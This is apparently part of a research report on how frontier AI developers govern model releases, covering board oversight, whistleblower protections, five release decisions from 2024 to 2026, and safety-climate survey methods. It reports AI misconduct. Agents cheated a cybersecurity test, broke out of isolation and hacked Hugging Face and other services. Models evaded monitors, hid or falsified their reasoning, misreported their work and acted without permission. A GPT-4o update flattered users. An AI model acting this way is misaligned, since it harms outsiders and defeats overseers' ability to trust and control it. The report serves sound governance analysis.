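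Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company properly. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they share responsibility for the decisions they oversee. The attorneys general required one director besides Kolter to sit only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joins the committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement.

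The trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, which makes them more independent than most directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust also acts mainly by choosing directors, so outside the narrow cases where Anthropic's policy requires its approval, it would have to change the board before it could change a release decision.

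At Google DeepMind, the people who review a release work for the company that wants to sell it. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure after Google bought it in 2014, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Meta's board can advise Zuckerberg, but he can outvote all other shareholders combined if they try to replace him.

None of the four gives an outside reviewer a veto. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei has called for external evaluation of AI models and that Altman has endorsed the idea. But finding a danger doesn't give an evaluator the right to block a release. Governments can have more power. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model in Europe.

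### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the non-profit's board had full legal control of the company and no duty to make money for investors. Four of its six members voted for the dismissal. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

Within three days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, also signed the letter. On the fifth day, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four left the board.

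The board's legal authority to remove Altman was not in serious doubt. A law firm that later reviewed the removal for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. But the board couldn't keep the company running without its staff. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI would have had few people left to build or test its models, and those employees could have continued their work at a company whose board had no special duty to safety.

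People disagree about why the employees sided with Altman. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened that sale. Many also trusted Altman or resented the board for giving them almost no explanation, and some may have signed the letter because everyone around them had. The letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered. The board might have kept more support if it had presented its evidence on the first day.

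The role of safety in Altman's dismissal is disputed too. According to OpenAI's summary of the law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told the board a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features, but that Toner found it had approved only one. These accounts are partly compatible, since directors who can't trust what they're told about safety reviews have reason to worry about safety even if no particular product alarms them.

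Removing a popular chief executive is also much more drastic than delaying a model. Staff who would leave over a dismissal might accept a two-month delay, especially if the people asking for it explained the danger. Kolter's account of two delays without pushback is consistent with this. The 2023 crisis therefore casts most doubt on whether the board could impose a long or permanent halt that the chief executive opposes, because staff and investors would have a similar reason to resist.

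### Why warnings stall

A committee can't act on a danger it hasn't heard about. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries in 2003, 85% said they had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They feared being seen as troublemakers, damaging relationships or suffering retaliation, and many thought speaking up would change nothing.

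In 2026, a warning at OpenAI stalled because staff underestimated the danger. AI agents in a cybersecurity test had been getting around the barriers meant to isolate them. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fear of speaking doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since staff had noticed the warning signs and discussed them. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before the attack.

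Staff also need to believe that someone is there to act on a warning. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even a reorganisation that keeps every tester in their job could discourage staff from raising warnings if they take it as a sign that the work has lost status.

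Claims of retaliation are hard to check because outsiders rarely see the personnel records that could settle them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, said the company had reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security and later cited the memo as a reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Whichever side is right, such a dispute may make colleagues more cautious about raising concerns.

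Confidentiality agreements can also stop people from speaking after they leave. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing staff, under threat of losing their shares, to sign agreements that banned them from criticising the company for life and from revealing that the ban existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents containing such terms that he had signed. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the ban.

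A threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Dropping it didn't free former staff to speak openly about everything, because ordinary confidentiality rules still protect trade secrets, which can include test results and descriptions of security weaknesses. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal.

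California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The act also protects reports that a developer has violated it.

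Employees can take these reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and inform officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

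The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming would have to rely on more general laws. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. Not For Private Gain also argues that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the act, is weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. If so, OpenAI could break a promise in the older framework without violating the act, and an employee who reported the breach would have to show that it created a catastrophic danger.

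### Leaders under pressure

One view is that leaders decide most of what happens at a developer, so its safety depends heavily on who runs it. The experiments with supervisors support this view, as does the fact that few people approve releases at each company. The opposing view is that leaders have little choice, because if they give up too much growth, investors and staff will replace them or rivals will take the company's customers.

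Anthropic's change of policy favours the second view. The same founders who committed to pausing later dropped the commitment, citing competitors, which suggests that the company's situation had changed more than its leadership. But the founders may also have changed their minds about what is dangerous, and different leaders might have kept the commitment and accepted the consequences.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model shows that a company can hold back a product without replacing its leader. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had set. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Altman gave the keynote speech at OpenAI's developer conference the next day. But the delay came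 when much of the industry was calling for a slowdown, so he probably lost less support than he would have a year earlier. OpenAI hasn't said whether Altman, the advisory group or the board's committee made the decision.

The selection of leaders also hides some of the market's influence. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build frontier models under present conditions is unlikely to found a company that builds them, or to raise billions of dollars for one. The chief executives researchers can compare have therefore already accepted a good deal of risk. They may disagree about a three-month delay but agree that their company should keep building frontier models, and a study of their decisions would then understate how much personal values matter.

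Zuckerberg's position helps to separate the two kinds of pressure. He controls Meta's votes, so he can't lose his job for being too cautious, but Meta can still lose customers and researchers to its rivals. His control should make him freer than Altman to hold a model back if leaders hurry mainly because they fear removal, but it won't make much difference if they mainly fear falling behind.

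## Release decisions compared, 2024 to 2026

Most release decisions leave almost no public record, but outsiders know enough about five of them to compare the pressures on each with its result. OpenAI made four, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the other. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive for all four, so a change of chief executive can't explain why the company rushed one launch and cancelled another.

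### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It said the model scored no higher than "medium" in any category of its Preparedness Framework, which then allowed releases at medium or below. OpenAI published the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, on 8 August. According to the card, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model between early March and late June, so some were still testing after the launch, when OpenAI had not yet released the new voice features.

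Unnamed employees said the safety tests were rushed. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before the tests for catastrophic risks began, and that staff had squeezed those tests into a week. OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for the tests, and that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference.

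The Journal reported that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. This may refer to the system card's rating of the persuasiveness of the model's writing, which was just above the threshold between low and medium. A medium rating would not have stopped the release.

OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said the tests had been thorough enough, but that staff had agreed not to work that way again. Nobody has shown that a longer test would have produced a different rating.

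If OpenAI had delayed GPT-4o's launch, it would have lost the chance to present before Google's conference. In June 2024, it did postpone the model's new voice mode by a month, partly to make it better at refusing certain content. This was embarrassing because OpenAI had already shown the feature on stage, but Google's conference was over by then.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The updated model did well in automated tests and was popular in a trial with a small share of users.

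Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly thinking of its tone and didn't call it sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk but didn't test for it before release. It therefore had to weigh the testers' impression against good quantitative results, and it released the model based on those results.

The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company called the release a mistake and promised to block future launches over behavioural problems, even when the metrics looked good.

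The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users of the new version were more likely to return daily, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too eager to validate users. If the report is accurate, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

OpenAI didn't mention a deadline or a rival. Waiting would probably have done the company little harm, since its customers already had an earlier version of the same model.

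### Grok 4 and its missing documents

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, including praise for Hitler. xAI published no system card with the new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It published results on 20 August, 42 days after the release.

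OpenAI had taken even longer, 87 days, to publish the full card for GPT-4o, but it had given the overall risk ratings on launch day. xAI published nothing comparable when it launched Grok 4. Its August card reported that the model beat human experts on some biology tests, and described filters to block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. For the six weeks before that, people outside xAI had no official results to help them judge how dangerous the model was or how well it was protected against misuse.

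Musk had said in late June that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the industry expected OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, that summer. It isn't publicly known who approved the release or whether anyone at xAI suggested waiting. If the test results were ready, publishing them would have taken a few days of staff time. If they weren't, waiting for them could have used up much of Grok 4's head start on GPT-5, which came out on 7 August.

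### GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test that staff had allowed to continue despite earlier warning signs. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and that OpenAI had deliberately left their safeguards off. The agents also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened.

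OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools.

On the night of 6 August, after new tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release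 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

#### Did the attack cause the pause?

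OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for the two-week pause. It told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman attributed the pause to faster progress in the models' capabilities, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as a pause after the attack to strengthen the systems used for training.

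Three things suggest that the attack had an effect of its own. OpenAI stopped some work before it reached its conclusion about Astra. The training pause covered more than Astra. Many of the new controls address what went wrong in July, such as gaps in monitoring and in the barriers between test environments and the internet.

OpenAI would probably have slowed Astra down even without the attack, because its framework already required safeguards for Critical models during development. The attack seems to have made the slowdown broader and more urgent, and it may have made staff more willing to believe a worrying test result.

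#### The cost and the release

OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitored work needs about 20% more computing than it would without monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was or how much revenue the company lost.

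By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI also reported that its safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack. In a simulation based on the test that led to the attack, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

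OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and most paying customers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which reduced the danger while still letting the company sell most of what the model could do.

OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was harder than Sol to monitor through its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged this acceptable because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

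Competition was still strong. OpenAI claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as trying to regain the initiative. Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic's plans determined the release date.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than a month after the original Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had planned to launch it in October.

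Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue without permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even if this might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Journal's account.

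GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by giving up less often when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain on a trade-off in safety decisions. Persistence is useful to a customer, but not when the model continues with something it should have asked about.

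OpenAI was already under pressure over a separate incident on 20 September, when a research model in training got around the company's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among those models.

Shelving the model was probably a smaller setback for OpenAI than cancelling a whole generation would have been. OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company also hoped to train new versions from the same underlying model. But it lost an upgrade to its best product and had to announce the decision the day before its developer conference. Altman called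 the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

### The five decisions side by side

In the table, C means the company or a named person connected with it has confirmed the fact. R means the fact comes from press reports with unnamed or unclear sources, and U means it is unknown.

| Decision | Known beforehand | Who decided | Deadline or rival | Cost of waiting | What happened |
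|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Risk rated medium or lower (C); main tests took about a week (R) | Leaders set the date (R); which ones (U) | Google's conference the next day (C); wish to go first (R) | Launching after Google (R); money (U) | Launched on the planned date (R); full system card 87 days later (C) |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users liked it, some testers had doubts (C) | U | U | U, probably small | Withdrawal began within days (C) |
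| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI had run some tests (C); results at launch (U) | U | Musk's target of early July (C); role of GPT-5 (U) | U | Test results published 42 days later (C) |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical cyber capabilities, harder to monitor (C) | U | Role of Anthropic's models (U) | Two-week training pause, extra computing (C); revenue (U) | Delayed, then released with limits (C) |
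| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest and more likely to exceed its instructions (C) | U | October launch (R) | U | Shelved (C) |

The column on who decided is nearly empty. OpenAI hasn't said who made its four decisions or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. This makes it hard to test any explanation based on the decision-makers' values. The costs are also mostly unknown, so it's hard to say how strong the incentives were.

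### What the two explanations predicted

Nobody published a forecast of these decisions based on either explanation, so the fairest test is to compare each decision with what each explanation might have led someone who knew the circumstances but not the outcome to expect.

**GPT-4o launch.** The incentives alone made it likely that OpenAI would keep its launch date, because Google's conference was fixed and any harm would fall mostly on other people. Culture could also explain the decision, if leaders valued products more than testing. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI and resigned that week, wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to products. But the employees who complained about the rush evidently cared about testing, and they still didn't get more time because they had no authority over the date.

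**GPT-4o update.** Both explanations fit again. If a company judges its work by user ratings and daily use, its staff have a reason to release a model that does well on both. A culture that accepts numbers but not impressions as evidence would lead to the same choice. A third, simpler explanation is that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and didn't understand the problem. Competition explains little here, since nobody has identified a rival or deadline that made the update urgent.

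**Grok 4.** xAI released Grok 4 without a safety document, unlike some of its competitors. Anthropic published a system card on the day it released Claude 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model that spring. These differences between developers facing similar competition suggest that competition alone did not determine their decisions, and that factors inside each company mattered.

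The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI an F for risk assessment, compared with C+ for Anthropic and C for OpenAI. The reviewers finished scoring before Grok 4 came out, so that release didn't influence the grade. But they relied heavily on what companies had published, so the match between the grade and the later release partly shows that xAI continued to publish little. The index also measured practices rather than values, and xAI, as a newer company trying to catch up, may have had fewer safety staff and more to gain from speed.

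**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI delayed the model, which it considered better than its main competitor's, and accepted higher computing costs. This contradicts the claim that commercial pressure always wins, which predicted a quick release. The cultural explanation predicted the delay if the company's leaders meant what they had written in their framework.

Incentives had changed too. Earlier in 2026, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers and had forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face attack, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Releasing a powerful hacking model a few weeks after such an attack would have risked a forced withdrawal, so a chief executive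 who cared only about profit might also have waited.

The attack could also have changed decisions by giving OpenAI new information. Before July, staff might have cared about safety but believed that isolated test environments would contain the agents. The attack showed that this belief was wrong. Staff who had held it would become more cautious even if their values and rewards stayed the same.

OpenAI had also reorganised its safety leadership in July. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report, says that Johannes Heidecke left and Jain became his interim replacement, reporting to Mia Glaese, the head of research and safety. The company wanted to involve safety staff earlier in model development and launch decisions. In August, Glaese said that staff couldn't resume paused work until they had met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten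 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The reorganisation, the attack, the government's involvement and the test results on Astra came so close together that nobody can measure the effect of each.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra seems like stronger evidence that values shaped the outcome, because researchers raised concerns and the company gave up a planned product. But Altman's explanation implies that the model's faults would have annoyed paying customers, so shelving it may have been good business.

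The evidence that values shape release decisions would be stronger if a developer had held back a model that customers wanted and that mainly endangered other people, at a high cost and without a recent scandal. None of the five decisions meets all these conditions. Astra comes closest because its cyber capabilities threatened outsiders, but OpenAI delayed it after a scandal and then released it. The evidence for incentives has a similar gap, since in none of the cases did pressure to launch increase while the developer's staff, rules and knowledge of the risks stayed the same.

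### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Future release decisions may be harder. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over models far more powerful than those they have released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debate told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

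The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives did not understand how serious the risks had become.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had made a similar point six days earlier, citing the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back to meet its standards. It also said it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

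Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to improve security.

The report doesn't show what most employees think. The two companies employ thousands of people, and Mills doesn't say how many of the sources work for them or how they came to speak to Axios. "Many" could mean a majority of safety researchers or a small minority of all staff. The sources' claims about the models are hard to check because outsiders can't test unreleased systems. But OpenAI disclosed in September that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, which makes the claim about hidden reasoning more plausible.

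If executives release these models despite widespread objections, it will be strong evidence that the values of ordinary staff don't determine what the company does. If they hold the models back, the reason will be less clear, because they might agree with their staff or fear another public incident. Politicians are also watching more closely. After the report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

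A developer also gives up less than it might seem by holding a model back from the public. It can still use the model for its own research or, as some people suggest, sell products made with the model's help. It would lose the income from selling access but could gain an advantage over rivals that don't have such a model.

Using unreleased models internally carries its own risks. Fortune reported that an unreleased model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Gioino reported that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said models inside the companies often haven't gone through much safety testing. A company that rarely releases models could therefore look cautious while accepting a great deal of risk inside its own network.

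Anthropic now also has public shareholders. It had listed on the Nasdaq by the time of the report, and its shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day the report appeared, though there is no evidence that the report caused the fall. Employees who own shares can now see every day what investors think of the company's prospects, and a long delay to a major model could lower the share price.

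### Decisions that nobody reports

The five decisions are a poor sample of what developers do, because routine releases and unannounced delays seldom make the news. Anthropic's delay to pretraining became public in a reply to a critical article, and the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested became public through a court case.

Selective reporting can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose developers make 100 release decisions, half of them in a week when a rival is about to launch. They cut tests short in 10 decisions in each half, so a rival launch makes no difference. But reporters find a race more interesting, and they uncover 8 of the 10 cases with a rival launch and only 2 of the 10 without one. Anyone who counts news stories will conclude that a rival launch makes rushed testing four times as common.

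The error can also make developers look more careful than they are. Companies have a reason to announce caution, especially after a scandal, but none to disclose that they ignored a warning. OpenAI published four posts about Astra's risks and safeguards between 7 August and 3 September 2026. The posts contain useful evidence, including some unfavorable to the company, but OpenAI chose what to include.

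OpenAI's prominence among the five cases is not evidence that it is more reckless than its rivals, because it has more users than most of them, its former employees have spoken to the press, and it has published detailed accounts of several mistakes. Disclosing mistakes can leave a company with a worse public record than one that keeps them secret. Google DeepMind and Meta may have made similar decisions without leaving enough evidence to reconstruct them.

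A fairer comparison would start with a complete list of the models each developer considered releasing, with each model's original target date and final outcome. No developer has published such a list. With one, researchers could check whether developers test for less time when a rival is about to launch, and whether this differs between companies.

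## How safety culture is measured

Without complete records of release decisions, outsiders need other evidence of how a company treats safety. The usual method is a staff questionnaire. Many of these questionnaires have "safety culture" in their titles, though most measure safety climate.

### From factories to hospitals

The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first safety climate questionnaire in 1980, after trying it in 20 Israeli factories. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, sort the questionnaire's 40 items by subject. Nine items concerned managers' attitudes to safety, and three concerned the effects of the pace of work. Another nine concerned how working safely affected a person's promotion and social standing, so the first survey covered incentives as well as values.

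Later questionnaires vary widely. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, report that earlier reviews found more than fifty themes across these questionnaires. Flin and colleagues compared 18 questionnaires in 2000 and found that 72% had a theme about management, but only 33% had one about work pressure.

Two widely used questionnaires are NOSACQ-50, for workplaces of all kinds, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's survey for hospitals. Researchers from the five Nordic countries developed NOSACQ-50, which Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues describe in *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (2011). The questionnaire has 50 items in seven dimensions, three about management and four about the workgroup. The Danish research centre NFA now offers it in 55 language versions, according to NFA's *Safety Climate Questionnaire*.

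AHRQ, the American agency, released its hospital survey in 2004 and a shorter version in 2019. The shorter version has 32 items on ten aspects of patient safety, including management support, staffing and work pace, and how the hospital responds to errors. The table shows three items from NFA's *Nordic occupational safety climate questionnaire* and one from the hospital survey.

| Item | Survey | Dimension | Favourable answer |
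|---|---|---|---|
| "Management places safety before production" | NOSACQ-50 | Management's priority, commitment and competence | Agree |
| "Management accepts employees here taking risks when the work schedule is tight" | NOSACQ-50 | Management's priority, commitment and competence | Disagree |
| "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time" | NOSACQ-50 | Workers' priority for safety and refusal to accept risk | Disagree |
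| "In this unit, we work together as an effective team" | AHRQ | Teamwork | Agree |

A survey can directly detect only the influences its items cover. NOSACQ-50 has several items on tight schedules, but none on pay, promotion, or who has the authority to stop work. If a company tripled its bonuses for early launches, none of the 50 items would measure the change directly, though staff might rate management's commitment to safety lower.

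### Writing the items

Kines and colleagues began with 67 items, some from earlier research and some new. To test whether ordinary people understood the 41 items about the workgroup as intended, they asked six people with no background in safety research to match cards showing the items to descriptions of the dimensions. On average, people matched an item correctly 52% of the time, and some items were misplaced by all six. The researchers then reworded, moved or deleted the worst items. They also had the questionnaire translated into the Nordic languages, then had other translators put it back into English to check that the meaning had not changed.

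The items in NOSACQ-50 begin with "We who work here" or "Management" because Kines and colleagues wanted each person to act as an observer of the workplace, and an answer to "I follow the rules" would describe only the respondent. They also chose not to ask about supervisors and senior managers separately, partly because workers may not be able to tell them apart and partly because the questionnaire would have become two or three times as long. This makes the questionnaire less useful for explaining release decisions, because an employee with a careful team leader and a reckless chief executive has to give one answer for both.

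Some items are worded negatively, so that a person who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. In the first trial, 93 of the 753 construction workers answered as if they hadn't noticed the negative wording, and the researchers excluded them. In a later trial, "neither agree nor disagree" often failed to work as a midpoint, so the researchers removed that option, and people with no opinion now have to take a side or leave the item blank.

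### Choosing who answers

A small company can survey everyone, but a large one may survey a random sample. In *AHRQ Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Version 2.0*, Sorra, Yount and colleagues (2019) recommend that hospitals with 4,000 or more staff invite at least 750 of them. They assume that half will reply, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, and it assumes that people who reply resemble those who don't.

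The organisers also have to choose between an anonymous survey, in which nobody can connect answers to a person, and a confidential one, in which the organisers can make the connection but promise not to reveal it. A confidential survey lets them send reminders only to people who haven't replied, but staff may be less frank. Sorra and colleagues warn that some worried employees will even cross out the code that identifies their hospital on a paper form.

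To protect staff, organisers of hospital surveys are advised not to give a hospital any report if fewer than ten people complete the survey, or separate results for a group with fewer than five respondents. They can combine small groups instead. At an AI developer, however, this could mean that the answers of a four-person team testing for the most serious dangers are merged into a larger department's results, even though those answers might be the most informative in the company.

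### Turning answers into scores

NFA's *Analysing NOSACQ-50 data* explains how survey organisers score NOSACQ-50. They give each answer 1 to 4 points, reverse the points for negative items, and average the items in each dimension. For example, someone who disagrees with the negative item that management looks the other way when people are careless gets 3 points, the same as someone who agrees with a positive item.

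Hospitals use the percentage of favourable answers instead. In one of Sorra and colleagues' examples, 71%, 64% and 75% of staff give favourable answers to the three teamwork items, so the hospital's teamwork score is the average, 70%. This score is easy to understand but doesn't show how negative the other answers are. Two wards can both score 60% even if the remaining 40% of staff are neutral in one and strongly negative in the other.

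Researchers decide which items belong together partly by using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer in similar ways. If workers who say that management ignores risks also tend to say that it hides information, both answers may reflect a single underlying opinion of management. Kines and colleagues expected the management items to form one dimension. Three dimensions, covering commitment, empowerment and fairness, fitted the data slightly better. But the correlations between them ranged from 0.83 to 0.86, so workers who thought well of management in one respect usually thought well of it in the others.

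Factor analysis can't show why answers go together. Staff may rate their managers highly on several questions because the managers are good at all those things, or because they like the managers. The groupings also often change from one workplace to another. Other researchers who used Zohar's questionnaire or variants of it in different countries and industries found different groupings, but Cooper and Phillips found similar ones when they surveyed the same packaging plant twice, a year apart.

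### From individual answers to a group score

An average describes a team's climate only if its members broadly agree. If half the team say that safety comes first and half say it never does, the average falls in the middle, even though no one on the team holds a middling view.

The most common check is an agreement index called *r*<sub>wg</sub>, which O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains. It compares the variance of the team's answers, *s*², with the variance that would result if people answered at random, σ²:

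*r*<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − *s*²/σ²

With *A* equally likely options, σ² is (*A*² − 1)/12. On a five-point scale this is 24/12, or 2.

Suppose five people answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, which gives a mean of 4. Three answers equal the mean and two are one point away, so the squared differences add to 2. Dividing by four (one less than the number of people, as is usual for a sample) gives a variance of 0.5. The agreement is then 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, where 1 would mean everyone gave the same answer.

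If the answers are instead 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the variance is 4, twice what random answers would produce, and the index is −1. Researchers often reset negative values to zero, but O'Neill notes that this discards information. A strongly negative value suggests that the team has split into opposing groups, which a manager would probably want to know.

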